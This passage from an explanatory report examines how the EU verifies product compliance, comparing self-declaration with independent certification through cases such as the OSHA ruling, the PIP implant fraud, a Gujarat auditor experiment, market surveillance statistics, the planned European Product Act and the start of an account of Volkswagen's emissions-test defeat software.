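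The rules may change again before the transition ends. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the regulations on medical devices and diagnostics. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that commentators have focused on the devices half, which would relax classification for some products and end fixed five-year recertification. The changes for diagnostics, Trevino adds, have the same legal force. The European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

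### Medical apps that may be in the wrong class

Everyone agreed on what the rapid tests were and which law covered them, but a maker of medical software can go wrong earlier, when it decides whether its product is a medical device and which class it belongs to. Software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is a medical device and needs CE marking, while a fitness tracker or a digital notebook does not. Under the old Medical Devices Directive (93/42/EEC), the maker made both decisions in the first instance. Devices fell into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, and the maker could certify the product without a notified body only in class I.

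Researchers at RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, collected 271 health apps from app stores and Dutch health websites (van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2019, *Apps under the medical devices legislation*). They judged from the public descriptions that 56 of the apps were medical devices, and found no CE marking for 36 of those (64%).

The true share of unmarked devices may well be lower. The researchers had 40 doubtful cases, including four apps that had a CE marking although RIVM did not consider them devices. They could not open 13 to look for a mark, found no contact details for two more, and were still unsure whether nine others were devices. They wrote to the makers of the remaining 16, and three replied. One persuaded RIVM that its heart rate monitor was not a medical device. Another, which had consulted a lawyer, insisted that its questionnaire app was a device, although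 RIVM disagreed. The third was still obtaining the marking. If specialists and lawyers can disagree about whether an app is a device, some of the missing marks are probably honest errors.

RIVM also did not test whether any of the apps worked. The Dutch health inspectorate (IGZ) had checked a little more closely in 2013, when it asked the makers of 21 software products for their files. IGZ's *Marktverkennend onderzoek software als medisch hulpmiddel* (2014) lists eight products without CE marking, three of which the inspectors judged to be medical devices, though the accompanying text mentions only two. One was software that emergency call centres used to decide how urgent a case was. The products with CE marking included five mobile apps that the inspectors agreed were devices, for example because they made a diagnosis or calculated a treatment. Four of the five makers did not supply a risk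 analysis, which the law requires. The sample is tiny, but the inspectors could find that the risk analyses were missing just by checking the paperwork.

The law has since become stricter about classes. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher and so needs a notified body. RIVM put 33 of its 56 apps in class I under the old rules but only nine under the new ones. One app went from the lowest class to the highest. It predicted the risk of death within three months for patients with liver disease, a score used to decide who gets a donor organ first. These makers had not necessarily misclassified their apps in 2018, because the old rules still applied. But a maker that leaves such an app in class I today, other than under the transitional rules for older products, skips the outside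 examination, and its declaration is false even if the app's predictions are excellent.

A laboratory comparison like the German one would not reveal that kind of error, and might never include the app. An authority that samples only products with CE marking will miss every product whose maker decided it needed none. The same gap could open under the AI Act, which lets some providers judge themselves exempt. To find such products, an authority has to search for unmarked ones, as RIVM did, and then get the makers to explain themselves. RIVM could only ask by email, whereas market surveillance authorities can demand the documents.

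## Self-declared and independently certified goods compared

The EU is moving most diagnostic tests from self-declaration to notified bodies because lawmakers expect an outside examiner to stop more bad products. That is plausible but hard to prove, because lawmakers mostly allow self-declaration for goods they consider less dangerous. We can therefore learn little about the procedure by comparing toasters with pressure vessels. And where self-declaration is allowed, some manufacturers, probably the more careful ones, pay for a certificate anyway.

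Suppose 1,000 models of hair dryer are on sale. Careful companies make 800 of them, and 2% of these are faulty. Careless companies make the other 200, and half of these are faulty. Three-quarters of the careful companies' models carry an independent certificate, and none of the careless companies' models do. Suppose also that the certifiers never notice anything wrong, so certification has no effect. A survey would still find faults in 2% of the certified models (12 of 600) and 26% of the rest (104 of 400). The whole difference would come from who had applied for a certificate.

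Measuring the effect of certification itself would require randomly assigning manufacturers to self-declaration or independent certification, or finding another way to compare equally careful companies. Most of the available evidence comes from organisations that did neither and had a stake in the result.

### A survey by the testing industry

TIC Council is the trade association of testing, inspection and certification companies, which sell a service that self-declaring manufacturers can do without. In 2022 its members bought 120 electrical products in seven EU countries and sent them to a laboratory. Of these, 85 (71%) did not comply with the relevant standards, according to *Consumer Goods in the EU*, a summary by BMTA, a British association of testing organisations.

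The study covered everyday products such as chargers, lamps, hair dryers, heaters, toasters and irons. Wennersten, the chief certification officer at a Swedish subsidiary of the testing company Intertek, bought 20 of them in four shops in northern Stockholm (Wennersten 2023). According to the certification company Nemko, all the products had a CE marking and none showed any sign of third-party assessment. Nemko adds that the laboratory had no ties to TIC Council and that the buyers chose "randomly" from the shelves.

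The products were picked off shelves, which is not random sampling in the statistical sense, because nobody knows what chance each model on the market had of being bought. The buyers worked for companies that profit from doubts about self-declaration, and they may have been drawn to products that looked badly made. An independent laboratory cannot correct for that. The sponsor can also influence the result by choosing which product types and clauses to test. The 71% is oddly high compared with the 48% of decorative lights that failed in CASP 2024, where officials were deliberately looking for suspicious goods.

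Intertek (2023) concludes from the study that the number of non-compliant self-declared products seems to be rising. TIC Council's previous study dates from 2017, and two rounds of purchases five years apart can't establish a trend. Even with perfect random sampling, a result based on 120 products would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

A more basic problem is that the 2022 study included no certified products, so it cannot show that they break the rules less often than self-declared ones. It is evidence that many self-declared appliances break the rules, which the official campaigns had already found.

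### Why the United States refused supplier declarations

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, had to decide whether self-declaration was good enough for electrical equipment. It requires most such equipment in workplaces to be approved by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA has vetted for competence and independence. The laboratory tests a sample before the product goes on sale, allows the manufacturer to use its mark, and then inspects each factory, usually two to four times a year.

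A European company could sell a photocopier at home on its own declaration but needed one of these laboratories to approve it for an American office. From 2007 the European Commission pressed OSHA to accept declarations instead. It claimed that the American system cost EU exporters €1.3 billion a year, but did not explain where the figure came from. OSHA had already turned down a similar proposal for computer equipment because neither side had supplied usable data. It asked the public for better evidence in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008).

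OSHA received 74 comments. The European employers' federation, BUSINESSEUROPE (2009), argued that manufacturers would save the cost of outside testing, but conceded that it had "only limited formal documentation" of the economic benefits. The Commission wrote that electrocutions had become rare in Europe. It also claimed that only one electrical product had caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years, a steam iron that the manufacturer had modified during production after a third party tested it. OSHA replied that the Commission had not explained which records it had searched.

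OSHA refused in December 2010. Its notice of the decision (2010), published under the same title, relies heavily on two European test campaigns. In the first, which began in 2006, authorities from 15 countries examined 226 portable lamps. They found technical faults in 162 (72%), including 74 with serious hazards. In the second, authorities from 20 countries tested 210 extension cords. Only one in six complied fully, and the authorities considered 58% unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or a recall.

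OSHA overstated the first result once, when it wrote that nearly half of the lamps tested had serious hazards. The 74 lamps with serious hazards were nearly half of those that failed, but only a third of those tested.

The Commission and several industry groups objected that the authorities had chosen lamps and extension cords partly because those products had a bad record. OSHA answered that this "misses the point", because the tests proved that self-declaration had let many unsafe products reach buyers. That is true, but some unsafe products get through any system. To justify a preference for certification, OSHA needed to know how many would have got through under its own certification system, and neither campaign compared certified lamps or cords with self-declared ones. OSHA acknowledged that the commenters agreed no such data existed in Europe or the United States.

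OSHA tried to make up for the missing data with accident statistics for 2005. Injuries from electrical equipment that kept people off work for about three days or more came to 0.46 per 100,000 workers in the United States and 0.87 in the EU. OSHA used the largest available estimate of the EU workforce, which lowered the European rate. But the two sets of figures came from different reporting systems with different categories, and OSHA noted that neither counted injuries from non-compliant products. The rates for all contact with electricity differed by nearly the same ratio, at 1.76 and 3.01. This suggests that much of the difference came from working practices, the way countries record accidents or Europe's higher mains voltage, none of which depends on who certifies the equipment.

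The most direct evidence for certification came from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the approved laboratories. UL reported that 16% of information technology equipment, 31% of appliances and 45% of lighting failed when manufacturers first submitted them. It estimated that at least a fifth of the products it received would otherwise have gone on sale with faults. The Commission replied that manufacturers often send in prototypes to find out what needs fixing, and that a conscientious company would do the same tests itself. UL and the Commission are probably both right about some companies. But UL did not explain its method, and a first-time failure rate does not show how many manufacturers would have found the faults themselves before sale.

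### The burden of proof and the bill

OSHA could reject the proposal without proving that self-declaration was worse. American law allowed it to change the rule only if substantial evidence showed that the new system would give workers "a high degree of protection", so the existing rule would stand if the evidence was weak on both sides. The agency stressed that it was not calling the European system deficient for Europe's purposes. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that self-declaration causes more non-compliance, although advocates of certification can fairly point out that the Commission failed to produce better data after decades of running the system.

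OSHA also had to explain why American carmakers may certify the safety of their own cars. It argued that cars come from a few large, well-known companies for which a recall is extremely expensive, while electrical goods come from many manufacturers, some of them small, anonymous and based abroad, and a defect costs them much less. If this is right, self-declaration works best where a company has a lot to lose from being caught and authorities can easily find it. This would fit the European results, where refrigerators did far better than €10 gadgets.

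OSHA also objected to the cost. Without approval before sale, it would have had to check products afterwards, and it estimated the cost from market surveillance spending in two European countries. Finland spent about $3 million a year, or $0.60 per inhabitant, and the Netherlands about $20 million, or $1.20 per inhabitant. For 300 million Americans, those rates came to $180 million and $360 million a year. In its refusal, OSHA cited only the higher figure, alongside the roughly $1 million a year it spent on supervising its laboratories, out of a total agency budget of about $558 million.

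In 2008 OSHA called these estimates "simply illustrative", and they could be too high or too low. Testing a kettle model costs the same whatever the country's population, so scaling by population probably overstates the cost. But OSHA also noted that the Commission's staff considered European enforcement unsatisfactory. If they were right, matching European spending would not pay for satisfactory enforcement. One commenter's figures implied a cost of at least $600 million.

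The comparison with $1 million is also misleading because manufacturers pay the laboratories' fees, and OSHA could not say how much these came to. If the Commission's €1.3 billion were correct, certification would cost European exporters alone nearly $2 billion a year at the exchange rate OSHA used, several times the estimate for market surveillance. The figures do show that certification puts most of the cost on manufacturers and their customers, while self-declaration leaves governments to pay for surveillance, which they can choose not to fund in full. OSHA worried that Congress might not fund enough inspections.

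Some manufacturers wanted to keep the laboratories. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association had argued for doing so, according to *NEMA Position on SDoC Endorsed by OSHA* (2010), an article in the trade magazine EC&M. The association's members may have valued the safety record, protection from cheaper competitors, or both.

The United States and Europe also regulate toys differently. A 2008 law requires American manufacturers and importers of children's products to send samples to an accepted testing laboratory, while European toymakers can often self-declare. American authorities still do their own checks. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how inspectors at US ports screen children's products for lead with handheld devices and review importers' papers to verify that a laboratory tested the goods. A certificate, like a declaration, can be forged or belong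 to a different toy.

### Certified implants filled with the wrong silicone

The best-known European case of certification failing involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). Breast implants belong to the highest risk class of medical devices, so PIP could not declare conformity on its own. A notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. But for years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone gel instead of the medical-grade gel described in its files. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants.

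TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. The auditors did not test finished implants or examine the purchase records, which would have shown how little approved gel the company was buying. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A French court later sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

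In a case that a German patient brought against TÜV Rheinland, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the old medical devices directive to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take such steps only when they had evidence that a device might not comply, and PIP had hidden such evidence. The current Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

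One fraud is not enough evidence to estimate how often certification fails, and there is no count of the companies that notified bodies have deterred from attempting something similar. But the case shows why an outside examiner is of little use against deception if the examiner sees only what the company has prepared. PIP would have found it much harder to rig a chemical analysis of the gel in a few implants bought from a hospital supplier, and a market surveillance authority could have ordered one whether or not a notified body was involved.

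### Who chooses and pays the auditor

PIP also chose and paid its notified body, as manufacturers in the EU generally do. An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client. It is hard to tell from scandals whether this makes auditors dishonest, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it directly. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator, which required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions each year.

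The existing system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements would have cost a typical textile plant around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

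The researchers took 473 factories and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, which ran for two years. The other half carried on as before. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory by lot;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning;
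- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the pollution actually released in both groups.

| Readings near the end of the second year | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
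| Engineers' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in the audits, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors seem to have preferred to report figures just under the limit, which looked compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

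Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at factories in the new system than at those in the old one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. They had reason to, because the regulator was prepared to act on a bad report and had cut off water or power to about one factory in ten in the year before the study.

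The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting factories choose and pay their auditors and how much came from the repeat measurements. The researchers think the parts depend on each other. An auditor assigned at random can still take a bribe if nobody checks the readings, and an auditor whose readings are checked still gains from a reputation for leniency if factories do the hiring. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its permanent rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the study.

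The same incentive applies to notified bodies in Europe, as does the finding that rules on qualifications and rotation were not enough to counter it. The 29-point figure should not be applied to them, because they are not small audit firms selling reports below cost.

### What an outside examiner can be expected to add

Independent assessment probably reduces non-compliance, though nobody can reliably say by how much. Its most likely benefit is catching honest mistakes and neglect. A company that misread a standard or never ran the tests will learn of the problem before sale, and UL's failure rates suggest that there are many faults to catch, even if many of the manufacturers would have found them themselves. The benefit should be largest for cheap goods from companies with no reputation to protect. Such goods did badly in the joint European campaigns.

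A certificate gives much less protection against a company that sets out to deceive, unless the examiner arrives unannounced and tests products taken from the market. Many gas appliances and shop scales fail even though a notified body must assess them, which is another reason not to expect too much of certification. Only a check after sale will find a manufacturer that never applied for the certificate it needed.

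The choice between self-declaration and certification therefore matters less than it seems if nobody repeats the tests. Repeat measurements can check a manufacturer's claims as easily as an auditor's. In Gujarat, auditors in the new system knew there was a one in five chance that someone would repeat a given reading. A manufacturer deciding whether to run its tests properly would need to know the equivalent chance for its own product, which depends on how many products national authorities check.

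## How much checking national authorities do

In 2024, market surveillance authorities checked 102 products per million people in the EU, up from 82 in 2023, according to Commission figures cited by Ashton. That is roughly 46,000 products for a population of about 450 million. The EU has around 1,000 such authorities, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2025), so the average authority checked fewer than 50 products that year. The Commission calls this level of market surveillance "insufficient".

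### What the EU database records

Authorities log their investigations in ICSMS, the Information and Communication System for Market Surveillance. The European Commission's *Market surveillance* scoreboard uses this database to chart each Member State's investigations and cases of non-compliance in 2024, in total and per million inhabitants. Elsewhere the Commission concludes that national performance is "uneven". But the charts do not reliably show which countries check the most.

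Recording investigations became compulsory only a few years ago. The Commission thinks that some countries under-reported at first, which would explain part of the strong growth in recorded investigations since 2019. A country can rise in the ranking just by recording work it was already doing. An investigation can be anything from reading a label in a shop to a week in a laboratory, and the charts count each as one.

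Another problem is that dividing by population exaggerates how much checking small countries do. Much the same chargers are on sale in Estonia and Germany, and testing a model costs about the same in both. A small country that tests 100 models covers less of the market than a large one that tests 500, but its rate per inhabitant is far higher. Staff, budgets and laboratory tests would be better measures of effort, but the scoreboard does not chart them.

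Even the EU total is doubtful. For the Commission's 2025 report, the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 118 authorities, which reported 29,745 checks in 2022 on a single administrative requirement, that certain products have a responsible company in the EU. The database figure for 2023 implies that all 1,000 or so authorities together made about 37,000 product checks of every kind. Perhaps the busiest authorities answered the survey, or many checks never reach the database. The two sources probably also count different things, because checking this requirement often means only looking for an EU address on the packaging. The figure of 46,000 may be several times too low as a count of all checks, and is probably much too high as a count of laboratory tests.

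### What share of the market this covers

Coverage is hard to calculate because few product groups have a reliable count of the models on sale. Energy-labelled goods come closest, with around two million models in the EPREL database. Authorities checked 46,000 products in 2024, so they covered at most about 2.3% of these models. They also had to check toys, machinery, protective equipment and other products. If one check in ten was of an energy-labelled model, coverage was about 0.2%.

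That is a fifth of the 1% assumed earlier for phone chargers. If authorities chose products at random and used a laboratory test that finds 80% of faults, a fine alone would have to exceed about 500 times the yearly saving to deter a company. Some registered models are probably no longer in shops, so the true coverage would be higher, but many checks involve no laboratory test, which lowers the chance of detection. In EEPLIANT 3, authorities tested 265 products, about one for every 7,500 registered models.

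For imports, the Commission publishes a coverage rate directly. Customs officers checked product compliance in 82 of every million imports in 2024, or about one in 12,000, down from 203 per million in 2022. Ashton attributes the fall to the growing number of shipments. The last column of the table gives an estimate of the number of checks, based on the number of low-value parcels rather than all imports. This is crude, but online orders make up 97% of customs declarations.

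| Year | Low-value parcels entering the EU | Customs checks per million imports | Implied number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.4 billion | 203 | 280,000 |
| 2023 | 2.4 billion | 124 | 300,000 |
| 2024 | 4.6 billion | 82 | 380,000 |

On this estimate, customs officers did about a third more checks in 2024 than in 2022, while the number of parcels more than tripled. Parcels rose again, to 5.8 billion, in 2025. To get back to the 2022 rate at that volume, customs would have to carry out nearly 1.2 million checks a year, about three times as many as in 2024.

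### What the official evaluations could establish

The EU has rewritten its market surveillance rules once on weak evidence and may soon do so again. Before proposing the current regulation in 2017, the Commission evaluated the 2008 rules. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal panel that reviews the quality of such work, rejected the first draft on 7 April 2017. The board acknowledged the effort to collect evidence on non-compliant products but found that the draft "fails to deliver evidence-based findings and conclusions". Among other things, it wanted proof for the claim that penalties were too low. According to the annexes to the European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation* (2017), officials responded by moving findings from the annexes into the main text, explaining the limitations and examining each question separately. The board approved the new version on 31 May, less than eight weeks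 after rejecting the first, which was hardly enough time to gather much more evidence.

Part of that evidence was a public consultation with 239 replies, more than half of them from businesses. Of those who answered, 89% believed that non-compliance affected their products, but 45% could not estimate how common it was. Two-thirds could not say how much money their national authority lacked. A third of respondents said the main reason companies broke the rules was deliberate cost-cutting, while 27% said it was a lack of knowledge and 10% carelessness. If they are right, many false declarations come from companies that would respond to advice. But these are opinions, often about competitors, and nobody checked them against actual cases.

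The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) assessed the current regulation in April 2026. In the EESC's *Closing the gap between rules and reality*, its rapporteur Antje Gerstein, from the employers' group, writes that many authorities cannot carry out enough inspections for the size of the market. The low coverage of imports and energy-labelled goods supports this, although her article does not specify how much inspection would be enough. The EESC's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* recommends, among other measures, measurable indicators and funding tied to performance, which would at least make the shortfall visible.

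The Commission had planned to finish its own evaluation of the 2019 regulation before revising it. It later decided to do both together, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards. Journalists had already seen a draft of the new law when the evaluation appeared in October 2026.

### Why authorities check so little

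Money is the most obvious constraint. The duty to have a responsible company in the EU took effect in July 2021, but only one authority in Deloitte's survey reported extra budget to enforce it. Most saw no change in their costs, probably because they added an address check to inspections they were already doing.

Laboratory work is much more expensive. At the Commission's typical cost of €1,000 to €10,000 per model, testing 1% of the energy-labelled models in the EU database would cost between €20 million and €200 million. The country that pays for a test also gets only part of the benefit. If it proves that a heater is dangerous, authorities in other countries can rely on the finding instead of paying for their own test. Each government can reasonably hope that a neighbour will do the testing, and if enough of them wait, nobody tests the heater. Uneven effort is therefore likely to persist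 in a shared market even if every government wants safe products.

Sellers outside the EU are a different problem, because an authority may find a fault and have nobody to send an order to. Article 4 of the regulation was supposed to solve this by requiring products under 18 EU laws to have a responsible company in the EU. In the specific checks that authorities reported to Deloitte, the company's name was missing in 7% of cases and wrong in another 5%. A 2023 joint action on online sales found much lower compliance. Authorities from 11 countries examined 215 offers from sellers outside the EU. They asked each seller or manufacturer who was responsible in the EU, and 43% named a company. When the authorities wrote to those companies, only a third confirmed that they had accepted the role. Of the 215 offers, 31 (14%) complied.

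A responsible company is useful where one really exists. 72% of the authorities surveyed said such companies answered always or in most cases. But half had seen no change in the overall compliance of the products covered, and another 37% had no opinion. The European Commission acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Germany supplied 25 of the 118 responses from authorities, while France and Poland supplied one each. Only two importers and no authorised representatives replied. The data also come from the first two or three years of the new duty, which may be too early to see an effect.

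Direct sales to consumers make each check less productive. When a wholesaler imports 10,000 chargers in a container, one inspection can stop them all, and the wholesaler has a warehouse and a business to lose. If 10,000 customers order the same charger from abroad, the chargers arrive in separate parcels, and stopping one does not stop the rest. Authorities can ask the marketplace to remove the listing, but the seller may put it up again. *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny* (Soares, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that the marketplace Temu often penalised individual stores but left the sellers free to continue through other storefronts. Temu disputes this. Its British site alone has more than 100,000 independent sellers, over twice the number of products that authorities across the EU recorded checking in 2024.

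Customs officers could stop many of these goods at the border if they knew which ones to look for, but customs declarations do not name the responsible company, so officers have to open the parcel to check. The European Commission concedes that this "basically prevents any effective enforcement" of Article 4 at the border, although border enforcement was one of the article's main purposes. Seven of the ten customs authorities that answered the survey did check for the company's name, but it seems they mostly did so when they had opened a parcel for another reason.

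### Getting more out of few checks

Defenders of the present system can argue that authorities do not need to check many products if they pick the right ones. This is true up to a point, because the severity of the hazard matters more than the number of faulty products found. An inspector who finds one best-selling heater that catches fire does more good than one who finds 50 obscure gadgets that list the wrong address. The EESC also suggests using AI to spot patterns of non-compliance and direct inspectors to risky products.

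However, targeting can only partly compensate for the small number of checks. If 10% of products are faulty, a random check has a one in ten chance of finding a faulty one, so even perfect targeting can increase the number found only tenfold. Among a million imports, 100,000 would be faulty. If customs officers made 82 checks and found a faulty product every time, they would still catch fewer than one in a thousand of the faulty ones.

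The European Commission argues that the large share of checks that find non-compliance shows that authorities are using ICSMS and closer cooperation to target risky products. But the share would also rise if more products on the market were non-compliant, if authorities replaced label checks with laboratory tests, or if busy inspectors mainly logged the cases where they found a problem.

Deloitte's survey does not support the Commission's view either. On average, the authorities that responded found non-compliant products in 11% of their checks in 2019 and 9% in 2022. For products covered by Article 4, the share was 12% in both years. Better targeting should have raised these figures, unless the market improved at the same time. They are also far below the 66% failure rate in JACOP 2024, perhaps because a routine check may not involve a suspicious product or laboratory testing.

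An authority could measure its own targeting by checking a small random sample alongside its usual targets. Suppose that 40% of the targeted products and 10% of the random ones fail the same tests. Any given faulty product is then six times as likely to be targeted as any given sound one. If the random figure later rises to 20% while the headline figure for targeted products stays at 40%, more products on the market are faulty and the targeting has become less accurate.

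Targeting also gives an unknown seller of very cheap electronics more reason to fear a check, as intended, but a well-known company with tidy paperwork and few complaints has almost none. This is sensible as long as companies with good reputations make good products.

### The European Product Act

The Commission intends to replace the 2019 regulation as part of the European Product Act. The proposal was due on 6 October 2026, according to *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (Kroet, 2026), but the Commission published only the part on standards. Soares described the Act as delayed in late November, so in early December the debate still rests on a draft leaked in September and on requests from governments and lobby groups. Parliament and the Council will have to agree on the text once it appears, so the new rules are unlikely to affect inspections for some time.

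The most ambitious idea is a market surveillance authority for the whole EU. In 2017 the Commission considered central enforcement in certain cases but preferred a milder option. It raised the idea again in its latest consultation, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *A Product Market Surveillance Authority for the European Union* (2026). France called for such an authority in December 2025. The industry associations Orgalim and BusinessEurope also want one, but Ashton notes that they do not want it to take over the work of national authorities, which know their local markets better. Parliament has asked only for an assessment of whether the EU needs one. Retail-News' *TÜV fordert EU-Agentur für Produktsicherheit und Compliance* (2026) reports that the TÜV association, which represents German testing companies, also wants the agency to handle accreditation and designate notified bodies,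 so the association's own members would be among the companies it oversaw.

A central authority could test a heater once on behalf of all 27 countries, which would directly address each country's temptation to leave testing to its neighbours. It would need an adequate laboratory budget, because without one it would mostly coordinate national authorities that are also short of money.

Orgalim, whose members make machinery and electrical equipment, also wants minimum criteria for checks so that authorities carry out more of them. Its members complain that companies that ignore the rules undercut them. A minimum would stop governments from cutting inspections to almost nothing, but an authority under pressure could meet it by only checking labels. A target for laboratory tests, with part of the sample chosen at random, would be harder to meet with superficial checks but much more expensive.

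The leaked draft would pay for some of this through a market surveillance fee on imports. According to *Online shopping shake-up* (Tanti, 2026), the fee would reflect the estimated cost of checks and would be lower for goods imported in bulk than for single parcels. At the 2025 volume of 5.8 billion parcels, one cent per parcel would raise €58 million a year, enough for between 5,800 and 58,000 laboratory tests at the Commission's typical cost. This assumes that the authorities receive the money and that governments do not cut their own contributions in return. In the 2016 consultation, half of the public authorities supported fees on companies to finance controls, while 56% of businesses strongly disagreed. European manufacturers may find an import fee easier to accept, because those earlier fees would have fallen on businesses in general. Consumers would probably bear part of the cost.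 In a survey by the European consumer organisation BEUC, 43% of shoppers reported paying more after the EU introduced other charges on low-value imports in 2026.

Digital product passports have the widest support. A passport is an electronic record attached to a product. It identifies the product and holds information about its compliance. Certain batteries must have one from 18 February 2027. Parliament wants passports to replace declarations of conformity, as the new toy safety law already requires. BEUC (2026) expects them to help customs and market surveillance authorities but wants important safety information to stay on the product itself. Under the draft, marketplaces would have to check that a product has a passport or another record naming the manufacturer.

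With a product passport, customs could look up the responsible company without opening the parcel, which would fix the worst defect of Article 4. But the manufacturer would still supply the information, so a passport can be as false as a paper declaration. Passports might also remove a useful warning sign. In the 2025 electronics tests, products with faulty paperwork were more than twice as likely to contain too much of a restricted substance. If software fills in the missing fields for every seller, the paperwork may look complete even when the solder still contains too much lead.

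Consumer groups put more hope in making marketplaces responsible. BEUC's *Joint letter to EVP Stéphane Séjourné on the European Product Act* criticises the law for treating platforms as mere intermediaries, which leaves authorities reacting to one illegal listing after another. The draft would require platforms to remove a product once notified and keep it from reappearing. Platforms that failed to do so could in some cases become liable for the product. Anna Cavazzini, who chairs Parliament's consumer protection committee, wants the Commission to be able to ban business models that ignore EU rules. Liability would give platforms a reason to check sellers before any authority does. They would need to check carefully, though, because the 2023 joint action showed that the name of an EU company proves little until somebody contacts the company.

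Most of these measures target cheap goods from abroad. Yet in 2025, 1,648 (35%) of the 4,671 alerts that authorities sent through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid warning system for dangerous products, concerned products from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Alerts depend on where inspectors look, so the area's true share of dangerous products could be higher or lower. A parcel fee or a named EU contact does nothing to expose a large European manufacturer that has a known address and complete files, and whose product passes the official test.

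## Diesel cars that behaved differently under test

In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that many of its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019).

In the EU, a national authority must certify a prototype of each new car model before sale, a process called type approval. The United States requires a similar certificate from its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so self-declaration was not to blame. Every model had to pass an emissions test, so coverage, as defined earlier, was 100%, but the test's sensitivity to Volkswagen's software was zero.

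The test took place in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. The European schedule dated from 1990, lasted 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. Instruments measured several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to asthma and other lung disease. Manufacturers knew the whole schedule in advance, so they could program a car to recognise it.

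### Road tests in California

The discovery began with research that was not intended to find fraud. Scientists at the European Commission had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of NOx on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars in the United States, where the limit was much stricter.

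For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) rented two cars, got a third from a private owner and checked all three for fault codes. They drove the cars in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco with portable instruments on board to measure emissions. They kept the makes anonymous, but West Virginia University's news service, WVU Today (2015), later identified the two most polluting cars as Volkswagens. Both had the same engine, but to remove NOx, one stored the gas in a trap and the other injected a urea solution into the exhaust.

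| NOx in milligrams per kilometre (limit about 40) | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Third car, with urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US test in the laboratory | 22 | 16 | Not tested |
| Motorway, Los Angeles | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| City, Los Angeles | 989 | 809 | 70 |
| Mountain road | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| City, San Diego | 1,480 | 675 | No data |
| City, San Francisco | No data | 815 | 53 |

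Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test comfortably. The one with the trap emitted 68 times as much on the mountain road as in the laboratory. The laboratory test included a cold start, when engines usually pollute more, and the road tests did not, so the road figures should if anything have been lower. The third car stayed fairly close to the limit everywhere except in the mountains, which suggested that the technology could work in ordinary traffic.

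The researchers also drove the urea-equipped Volkswagen from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, almost 4,000 kilometres. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but stayed within it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so a single road test under those conditions would have cleared the car.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that the urea-equipped Volkswagen might have too small a catalyst, or might be using less urea so that drivers had to refill less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they took the good laboratory results as confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended. They warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. The project received about $69,387, just over a third of the budget the university had proposed, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). West Virginia University (2019) later acknowledged in slides that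 "serendipity played a major role".

### From a discrepancy to an admission

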